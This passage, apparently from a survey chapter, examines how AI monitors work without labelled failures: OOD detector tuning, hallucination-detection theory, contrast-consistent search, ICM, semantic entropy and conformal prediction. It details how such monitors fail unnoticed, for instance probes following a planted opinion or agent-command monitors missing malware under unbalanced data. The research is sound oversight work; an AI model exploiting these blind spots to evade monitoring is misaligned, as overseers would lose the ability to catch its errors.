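Adversarial images are normal images with tiny changes calculated to mislead the network. When the researchers tuned on these instead of on noise, VRA gained 14 points and rose from last place to second. The gain is substantial, although VRA's lead over ReAct is too small to mean much. The detector was the same in both cases, so researchers who tuned only on noise would have rejected a detector that others might recommend. KNN, which compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the training data, hardly changed.

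Artificial outliers also require someone to choose settings, such as how strong the noise is or how far to alter an image. Mondal and colleagues found that performance varied significantly with the noise level.

### Using held-out classes as stand-ins for failures

The last column of the table shows Mondal and colleagues' own remedy, which needs only the network's training data. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

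1. Remove between one and five of the ten classes at random, and train a new network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as outliers, since the new network has never encountered them.
3. Repeat this with different random choices, and find the detector settings that work best on average.
4. Use those settings with the original network, which learned from all ten classes.

The method depends on a conjecture that appears in the paper's methods section but not in its abstract. Mondal and colleagues conjecture that held-out classes lie close to the normal data, and that a detector tuned on them "will learn the true OOD/ID boundary" (ID stands for in-distribution, or normal). They expect a detector that can recognise these near outliers to recognise distant ones too.

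The results support the conjecture only in part. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the remedy beat tuning on either kind of artificial outlier in 10 of 12 tests for VRA and 10 of 12 for PLF. For ASH, tuning on adversarial images was often better. According to the paper's text, PLF scored best on all five outlier sets in one ImageNet experiment, but the paper's table shows it scoring best on only three.

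In a more revealing comparison on the two ImageNet benchmarks, Mondal and colleagues tested five detectors tuned on held-out classes against the same detectors tuned on real outliers supplied by the benchmark. For near outliers, held-out classes did as well or slightly better in eight of ten cases. For distant outliers, they did worse in all ten, by 0.25 to 3.4 points. The benchmark's outliers came from the same collection as one of the distant test sets, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the step from near to distant outliers is the least supported part of the conjecture.

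The remedy also has limits that these experiments could not show. The held-out photographs come from the same collection as the normal ones, so they do not represent a cracked lens or a smoke-filled aisle. The method also needs normal data sorted into classes, but the warehouse supplier's recordings have only one label, "uneventful", so there are no classes to hold out.

Real failures can be worse than stand-ins for tuning, though, if they are unrepresentative. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tested the remedy on radio signals, where the task is to notice a transmitter that the network does not know. The network learned to recognise three base stations from recordings made on two days, and a fourth station served as the unknown transmitter. When they tuned PLF on the fourth station's signals from the second day and tested it on that station's signals from the first, PLF scored 45%, which is worse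 than guessing. When they tuned it on held-out classes instead, it scored 93%. They think that PLF, which has seven settings, had overfitted to one day's signals. With the two days swapped, both ways of tuning scored about 76%, probably because the unknown signals overlapped with the familiar ones.

A monitor has to assume something about how outliers differ from normal data. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that learning to detect outliers is impossible in several settings, and gives conditions under which it becomes possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable even if normal inputs and outliers never overlap. It also gives a method that needs no examples of failure, but assumes that the normal inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, and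 that all outliers lie outside it.

### Group labels in the validation set

Research on *group robustness* uses labels in the same way. It tries to make a classifier accurate for every group of inputs, not just on average. In Waterbirds, a standard task, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the network learns to rely on the background and often misclassifies a waterbird on land. Researchers call such a misleading link a *spurious correlation*. They measure success by *worst-group accuracy*, the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst.

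*Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a method that needs no group labels for training. The method trains a network for a limited time and collects the training photographs the network gets wrong. Waterbirds on land are about 16 times as common among these errors as in the whole training set. A second network then trains on the same data, with each misclassified photograph repeated many times.

The method requires choosing how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong. The paper uses a validation set with group labels to make these choices. It also reports results when the choices are based on average accuracy, which needs no group labels.

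| Method and basis for choosing settings | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA (hair colour), worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just Train Twice, group-labelled validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Just Train Twice, average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary training, group-labelled validation set | 72.6% | 47.2% |

On both data sets, ordinary training tuned with group labels did better than the new method tuned without them. The paper points out this dependence, and its full title says only that the method avoids *training* group information. It also shows that a small number of labels can be enough, since Waterbirds needed only 119 labelled photographs. But someone must already know that the backgrounds are the problem in order to label them.

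This practice is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares "ultimately rely on group information for final model selection". *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the methods it compares by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all, which makes the dependence easy to see.

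*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses the predictions of a biased classifier, one that relies on a shortcut, in place of validation labels. If this classifier mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the photograph probably shows a waterbird on land. This works only if the classifier relies on the shortcut that matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a possible failure of this kind. On one data set, selecting a model with group labels from an automatic tool was about as good as picking one at random, possibly because the tool had found a different correlation from the intended one.

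Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports more success without using group labels at any stage. The method alters every training image in a fixed way and records where the fully trained network's answer changes. The answer changes far more often for images that do not fit the shortcut, because the network has memorised them individually. Retraining with more weight on the images whose answers changed raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels. The method still assumes that the images whose answers change are the ones that contradict the shortcut.

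### A theorem about detecting false statements

These experiments leave open whether a cleverer monitor could always do without examples of failure. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) answer this mathematically for one kind of failure, the *hallucination*, which is a fluent but false statement by a language model.

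They describe detection as a game. They use *language* to mean the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a list of candidate languages *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, one of which is the set of statements that are true in the actual world.

1. An adversary secretly picks the true language *K* from the list. It also picks a set *G*, which contains everything the language model can output.
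2. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one true statement. It may choose the order and repeat itself, but every true statement must appear eventually.
3. The detector may ask a finite number of *membership queries*: whether a statement belongs to a particular candidate language, and whether the model can output it.
4. The detector then answers whether the model hallucinates, meaning whether *G* contains anything outside *K*.

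The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its answers are correct. It must achieve this whatever the adversary picks.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers in place of statements. *L*₁ contains all multiples of 1, *L*₂ all multiples of 2, and so on. Suppose the true language *K* is *L*₂, the even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because 3 is not even. A detector cannot single out *K* just by crossing out every candidate that lacks one of the numbers shown so far, because *L*₁ contains every number and is never crossed out.

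A detector can succeed with this list of languages, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The smallest number in *L*₂ is 2, the smallest in *L*₃ is 3, and so on, so a detector can guess that *K* consists of the multiples of the smallest number it has received. Once the smallest number in *K* has appeared, the guess stays correct, and the detector can check the model's outputs against it. The error in the example does not affect the theorem.

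Another list defeats every detector. Let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all numbers, and suppose the model can output every number. The model then hallucinates unless *K* is the set of all numbers.

- The adversary shows the number 1 again and again until the detector answers "hallucinates". The detector must do so at some point, because *K* could be {1}.
- The adversary then shows 2 until the detector answers "hallucinates" again, which it must because *K* could be {1, 2}.
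- The adversary continues in the same way with 3, 4 and every later number.

Every number eventually appears, so *K* is the set of all numbers and the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector has answered "hallucinates" infinitely often. As in the closed-door example, the detector cannot tell a small world from a larger one that has looked the same so far.

### Why detection is as hard as identification

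Karbasi and colleagues' main theorem covers every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any such list, a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could solve an older problem called *language identification*, which is to work out which candidate is *K* from true statements alone.

If a learner can identify *K*, a detector can use the learner's current guess. At step *t*, the detector takes the first *t* statements in some fixed order and checks whether the model can output any outside the guessed language. Once the guess is right, the detector will eventually reach a false statement if the model can produce one.

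The other half turns a detector into a learner. At each step, the learner crosses out candidates that lack a statement it has received. This eventually removes every wrong candidate except those that contain all of *K* and more. The learner also runs the detector on each candidate as if it were a language model's output. A candidate that is too large contains false statements, so the detector eventually reports hallucinations. The learner picks the earliest candidate on the list that passes both tests, and eventually this is always *K*.

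In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when each language on the list has a finite "tell-tale" set of statements that no smaller language on the list fully contains. For the multiples of 2, the set {2} is enough. In the list on which every detector fails, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside {1, …, *n*} for some *n*. Few lists meet Angluin's condition, so true statements are usually not enough for identification.

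The result reverses when the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. In the second version of the game, the adversary has to present every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector answers "hallucinates" as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model can output. This works for every countable list. If *K* is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the model can output 6, the detector will catch the error when 6 appears with the label "false".

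### From the theorem to practical detectors

The game differs from practice in several ways, many of which Karbasi and colleagues discuss. The detector has unlimited computing time, the training data contain no errors, and every statement is clearly true or false. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, because a task that is impossible with these advantages should be no easier without them.

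That argument holds for those simplifications, but the game is also harder than practice in some respects. The detector must succeed against every choice the adversary could make, and one false statement among infinitely many true ones counts as hallucination. A product could miss some errors and still be useful. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could recognise when the density of hallucinations exceeds a limit. The theorem also applies to detectors that assess a whole model, whereas most practical detectors assess one answer at a time.

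The positive result is weaker than it appears, because its detector never generalises from labelled errors to new ones. It finds an error only when the list of labelled statements reaches a false one that the model can output, and the proof puts no limit on how long this takes. Success "in the limit" also doesn't require any sign of when the detector's answers have become reliable. Developers have a finite number of labels, some of them wrong, and need a detector that works on statements nobody has labelled.

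Karbasi and colleagues call expert feedback, particularly negative examples, "critical and fundamentally necessary". Their theorem supports this only for lists that fail Angluin's condition, and only when the detector has no other source of information. In the multiples example, the detector didn't need labels because it knew which worlds were possible. The game also gives the detector no access to the language model's internal activations or to how often the model repeats an answer, so the theorem does not rule out methods that look for signs of truth in either.

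## Can truth be read out of a language model without labels?

A language model can output a falsehood even when its internal activations contain enough information to show that it is false. For example, a model that learned to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception. Researchers have built falsehood detectors that they call "unsupervised" or "zero-resource". Some read these activations, and others compare several answers from the same model. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem rules out neither kind. Many of these detectors do well on standard test sets, but those that read activations work only if truth is the most prominent pattern in the data, and those that compare answers work only if the model's errors vary. Checking whether either condition holds usually requires labels.

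### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question cannot be both "yes" and "no". It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a *contrast pair*. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true.
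2. Give both versions to the language model and record its activations, a long list of numbers for each version.
3. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference within a pair is that one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.
4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Its outputs for the two versions are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻.
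5. Answer "yes" if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above one half.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average over all questions of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The left-hand term is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the right-hand term, the *confidence loss*, gets smaller as one of the probabilities approaches zero. If *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the total loss is 0.25.

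This formula does not use the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect the probe to find them anyway, because truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the model's own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a further test, absurd answers were placed before each question to induce the model to answer wrongly. Most models were little affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe could expose a model whose outputs contradict its own activations, which would be useful for safety. But according to a footnote, a list of correct answers had a similar effect, which weakens the evidence because the absurd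 answers may have confused the model without making it imitate falsehoods.

### Why every yes/no feature passes

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the CCS loss is not specific to truth. Let *h* be any feature that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question begins with "Is". A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero CCS loss.

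- Its consistency loss is (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0.
- Its confidence loss is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero.
- Its answer is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*.

The loss cannot be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answers simply report the feature. The table shows this for four questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Begins with "Is"? | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss |
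| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 5? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are whales fish? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe has zero loss but gets two of the four questions right, the same as guessing. There are 16 ways to answer four yes/no questions, and each has a probe with zero loss. For the 600 training questions in a typical data set from Burns and colleagues, the number of such ways has 181 digits.

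Imperfect probes have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be converted into one that gives any desired set of answers with the same loss. One way is to swap *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for every question whose answer should change. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2, for example, leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer from "yes" to "no". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), a later analysis of CCS, takes the point for granted, saying that one would expect this consistency of any binary variable.

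The theorem doesn't prove that CCS will fail. A real probe can only use weighted sums of activations, so it cannot represent most of those patterns, and training may favour some over others. Farquhar and colleagues argue that training finds whichever feature is most *salient*, meaning most prominent in the activations. CCS therefore assumes that truth is the most salient feature that differs between questions. This assumption is hidden, since the original paper's abstract doesn't state it.

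### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To test the assumption, Farquhar and colleagues planted other features in the data. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They then trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment of most reviews, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added to each review. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with 100% accuracy. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

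Another experiment used a more realistic distraction, a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected something simpler, whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt.

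In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. A user who checked only the other topics would have missed the errors.

In T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training in following instructions, it took five mentions of Alice's opinion, rather than one, to produce a similar effect. On a topic-classification task, the random words often failed to distract the probes on Chinchilla. Both results fit the salience explanation, since the planted feature would not be the most prominent one in every model and data set.

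### Where the labels come back in

CCS divides questions into two groups but doesn't identify which group is "yes". The opposite of truth is also a yes/no feature, so by the theorem it has a probe with zero loss too. Burns and colleagues measure accuracy against the test set's labels with each group as "yes" and report the higher figure. They disclose this in the methods section, but the abstract describes the method as "purely unsupervised".

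Using labels to decide which of a probe's two groups is the true one barely inflates its scores. On 400 test questions, it would raise the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to about 52%. But a user without labels would not know whether a probe's answers were 71% right or 29% right. Burns and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no labels. If two statements are in different groups, one of them must be false, so the claim that both are true is also false. Whichever group the probe puts that claim in is the false one. They describe this as possible in principle and don't test it. Later work still uses labels for this step, such as *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection that uses its training labels to orient the CCS score.

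The data sets also had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and balancing them requires someone to know the answers. This balance matters because of the normalisation step. Suppose one activation equals 3 for any statement ending in "Yes", plus 1 if the statement is true and minus 1 if it is false. If half the answers are "yes", this activation is 4 for half of the "Yes" versions and 2 for the other half. The average is 3, and subtracting it leaves +1 and −1, which separates true from false. If every answer is "yes", the activation is always 4 and subtracting the average leaves 0, so normalisation removes the information about truth along with the information about the last word.

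Contrast pairs depend more on the designer's knowledge than the loss does. Burns and colleagues tried ignoring the loss and using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. This scored 70.1%, almost as much as CCS. So most of the success comes from choosing pairs that differ in truth and little else, which a person does by writing the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally improved the probes' accuracy, but nobody could have known which wording was better without labels.

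### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger signal than consistency within a pair. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a whole set of labels that fit together in the model's own judgement. The score of a set of labels is

*α* · Σ ln *P*(label *i* | example *i* and all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

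where *P* is the probability that the language model assigns and *α* is a weight. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how well the model can guess each label after reading all the others. Suppose there are four examples. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern the model can recognise and each gets 0.3, the sum is −4.8.

A set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict, so people supply simple rules against contradictions. For instance, two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if it falls, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

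The table compares ICM with training on human labels and with CCS. Wen and colleagues used labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two signs for CCS, which gives CCS an advantage in the comparison.

| Task | ICM | Human-supplied labels | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
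| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The human labels were the benchmark's correct answers for the first two tasks but came from single crowd workers for the third, where ICM did better than they did. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which another reward model scored as highly on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

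To show the method's limits, Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and asked the model which was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The concept of poem quality that the model had learned during its earlier training had nothing to do with the sun.

No amount of computing would have helped, for the same reason as in the closed-door example. A user who prefers the poem without the sun would give the algorithm the same poems and the same instruction, so the algorithm cannot score above 50% for both users.

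Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM cannot elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. They devote a section to this and repeat it among their limitations, but the abstract doesn't mention it. They also write that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

### Removing what made the test sets easy

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets favour these methods in three ways: no other feature is more salient than truth, the training examples are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can work out. They built data sets that lack each of these properties and tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They replaced ICM with a prompting method that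 needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

They also tested *easy-to-hard* probes, which learn from labels on an easy task and then have to work on a harder one. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger.

Canavan and colleagues had models pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. They then added a salient distraction, a line in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen one of the two answers. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changes in form had less effect. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed most by less than 2.

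Other tests used data that already contained two competing features. In one collection of political statements, each statement had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. The only exceptions were combinations of many PCA probes. When the question was whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched whether the comments were toxic at least as closely as whether they were explicit.

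**Unbalanced training data.** Someone monitoring an AI agent will have many records of safe behaviour and few or none of attacks. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A method with that score ranks the safe sequence above the malicious one in three out of four pairs, while guessing scores 0.5. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use this training set, reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

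The test may even have been easier than real monitoring. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could have gained some accuracy by recognising that model's style.

On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data when every training solution was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. According to the argument about normalisation, both methods should fail in both cases, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising.

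**Questions without an answer.** The last data set mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and uncertain ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. The figure would be close to 100% if the opinions all received the same middling score, and 50% if the scores for maths and opinions were equally spread out. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some scored above 0.8 on the maths. A user who trusted only the confident answers would still have accepted many verdicts on the opinions.

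Combining many probes, or mixing CCS with easy-to-hard training, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also used labels in the usual ways, to choose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems and the sign that gave the highest AUROC. A real user could do neither, so the methods might do worse in practice. They might also do better, because some of the data sets are artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and the Llama models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

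### Failures that raise no alarm

Canavan and colleagues' most important warning is that such a failure may go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe. People want unsupervised methods for tasks where they have no labels, such as detecting whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways that humans would not notice. Without labels they cannot measure accuracy on those tasks, so they can only test the method on a benchmark with known answers and hope that the result carries over.

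The theorem about CCS shows that a probe that tracks a professor's opinion can have the same low loss and equally confident answers as one that tracks the truth, so developers can't tell from the method's output which one they have. A supervised detector can also fail on new data, but its developers have labels for some of the data it learned from and can hold a few back to test it. Using an unsupervised detector avoids the expense of labeling but leaves developers without that test.

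### Agreement between samples

Another family of methods asks the model the same question several times instead of reading its activations. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reason that a model will repeat facts it has learned and vary the details it makes up. They had GPT-3 write 238 biographical passages, then generated 20 more versions of each. One variant asks a language model whether each new version supports a given sentence from the original passage, and scores the sentence by how often the answer is no.

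SelfCheckGPT calls its method "zero-resource" because it uses no external database. The method still needs a second program to judge whether two texts agree, and in one variant that program is a classifier trained on labelled examples of contradiction.

*Semantic entropy* turns the same idea into a measure of uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing. In its simplest version, the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If the ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten mean the same, it is 0. (Sebastian Farquhar is the first author of both this paper and the critique of CCS.)

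The method needs no labelled examples of errors. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a detector trained on labelled answers. The supervised detector did even worse when its training questions came from a different data set, which is an argument for doing without labels.

Semantic entropy assumes that a model's errors vary from sample to sample. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for a correct answer given ten times. The abstract of the paper that introduced the method says that it detects only *confabulations*, errors that are arbitrary and change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The introduction excludes misconceptions learned from the training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.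 The paper therefore discloses the assumption, although a reader who knows only the title could expect the method to detect more. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives a stricter condition, that entropy represents uncertainty accurately only if the training data match the real world and the model matches the training data without bias.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that do not vary across repeated samples. They call a model's main answer a *self-consistent* error if it is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

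| Detector | Needs labelled errors? | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | No | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | Yes | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, partly because Tan and colleagues selected the errors on which samples agreed. More worryingly, as models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector that relies on disagreement would therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

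Tests from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target confident misconceptions, while probes on activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors less frequent, so users still benefit from it, but it makes agreement between answers weaker evidence that they are right.

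Coding agents repeat mistakes too. According to *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Llama 4 consistently produced a wrong fix on 33 of 50 programming tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 19.

Comparing different models helps, because they often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But comparing models replaces one assumption with another, that the models' errors are independent. In *Confident and Wrong*, seven of the 50 tasks misled at least three of the four models.

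### Is truth usually the most salient feature?

Defenders of unsupervised methods can accept the theorem about CCS and reply that truth is salient enough in practice. They argue that a model has to keep track of what is true to predict text well, and that real film reviews don't end with the word "Banana". Good evidence supports this view. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on product reviews worked about as well on other tasks as probes trained on those tasks, and that a single contrast pair was sometimes enough. ICM nearly matched training on the correct answers for two benchmarks. Changes in tense and punctuation did little harm.

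*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) also makes a theoretical argument. It treats methods such as ICM as a way to prefer behaviour that is simple according to the pretrained model, and argues that no better prior is available in practice because that model has learned from the largest sample of data. Even the best available prior may be wrong about a particular concept, as it was about the sun. The paper also describes the full training process as semi-supervised, even though the coherence step uses no labels.

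The defence is weakest for the tasks that motivate this research. Benchmark answers come from people, so labels for what is true match labels for what a well-informed person would say. High accuracy therefore cannot show whether a probe has found truth or informed opinion. The difference matters only for questions where well-informed people are wrong, and those are the questions for which people want a method without labels.

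In 2022 Burns suggested that only a few features would resemble truth in this way, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. Even with a short list, someone would need to know the answer to at least one question on which the features differ to choose among them.

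It is reasonable to assume that truth is salient for ordinary factual questions, where people can check a sample of the answers. The assumption is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, since Canavan and colleagues made it fail with one sentence about a professor. Users can run a similar test by adding a random opinion to their own prompts and checking whether the method's answers follow it, which doesn't require knowing any correct answers. If the answers follow the opinion, the method is not tracking truth on that data. Passing the test rules out only that one distraction.

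## What does a distribution-free guarantee still assume?

Unlike the detectors that look for truth inside a language model, conformal prediction guarantees a particular error rate. This statistical method works with almost any model and replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one in, say, 90% of cases. Researchers call the guarantee "distribution-free", but it holds only on average, and only while new cases come from the same process as the cases used to calibrate the method. In a deployed system, that process includes the model's settings and whatever else is in its prompt.

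### From past errors to a prediction set

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with *split conformal prediction*, the simplest version. Suppose software predicts how far the warehouse robot will roll after it brakes, and engineers want a range that contains the true distance at least 80% of the time.

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data.
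2. Choose a *score* that measures how badly a possible answer disagrees with the prediction. Here it is the difference in centimetres between the predicted distance and the actual one.
3. Calculate the score for every case in a separate calibration set, where the true answers are known. Ten test stops give errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 cm.
4. Sort the *n* scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold. Here *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, and *α* is the acceptable miss rate. With *α* = 0.2 this is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so *k* is 9 and the threshold is 12 cm.
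5. For a new stop, the *prediction set* contains every answer whose score is at most the threshold. If the software predicts 80 cm, the set is the range from 68 to 92 cm.

For 90% coverage, *k* would be 10 and the range would run from 60 to 100 cm. For 95%, *k* would be 11, but there are only ten scores, so the method would return every possible distance. That range always contains the true distance, but it is useless. The engineers would need at least 19 test stops to get a finite 95% range.

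The same steps work when the model chooses from a list of answers. A common score for each answer is one minus the probability the model assigns to it, so the set contains every answer whose probability is high enough.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, and so do cards dealt from a shuffled pack.

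- Line up all *n* + 1 scores by size, including the new one. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the *n* + 1 positions. (Ties can only help.)
- The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the *k*-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1.
- The probability of that is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α* because *k* was rounded up.

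In the example, the probability is 9/11, or about 82%. The proof doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so a poor predictor makes the ranges wider but not less reliable. Unlike safe Bayesian optimisation, conformal prediction doesn't need a bound on how sharply an unknown function can vary. It does need calibration cases with true answers that the predictor wasn't trained on, because its errors on training cases would be unusually small.

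The 82% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With only ten stops, there is about a 15% chance that their threshold covers less than 70% of future stops, assuming the stops are independent and the errors vary continuously. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the actual coverage is usually within two percentage points of 90%.

### Any distribution, but the same one throughout

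The distribution-free guarantee holds whether the errors follow a bell curve, have two peaks or include rare huge values, but it may not hold if the errors' distribution changes.

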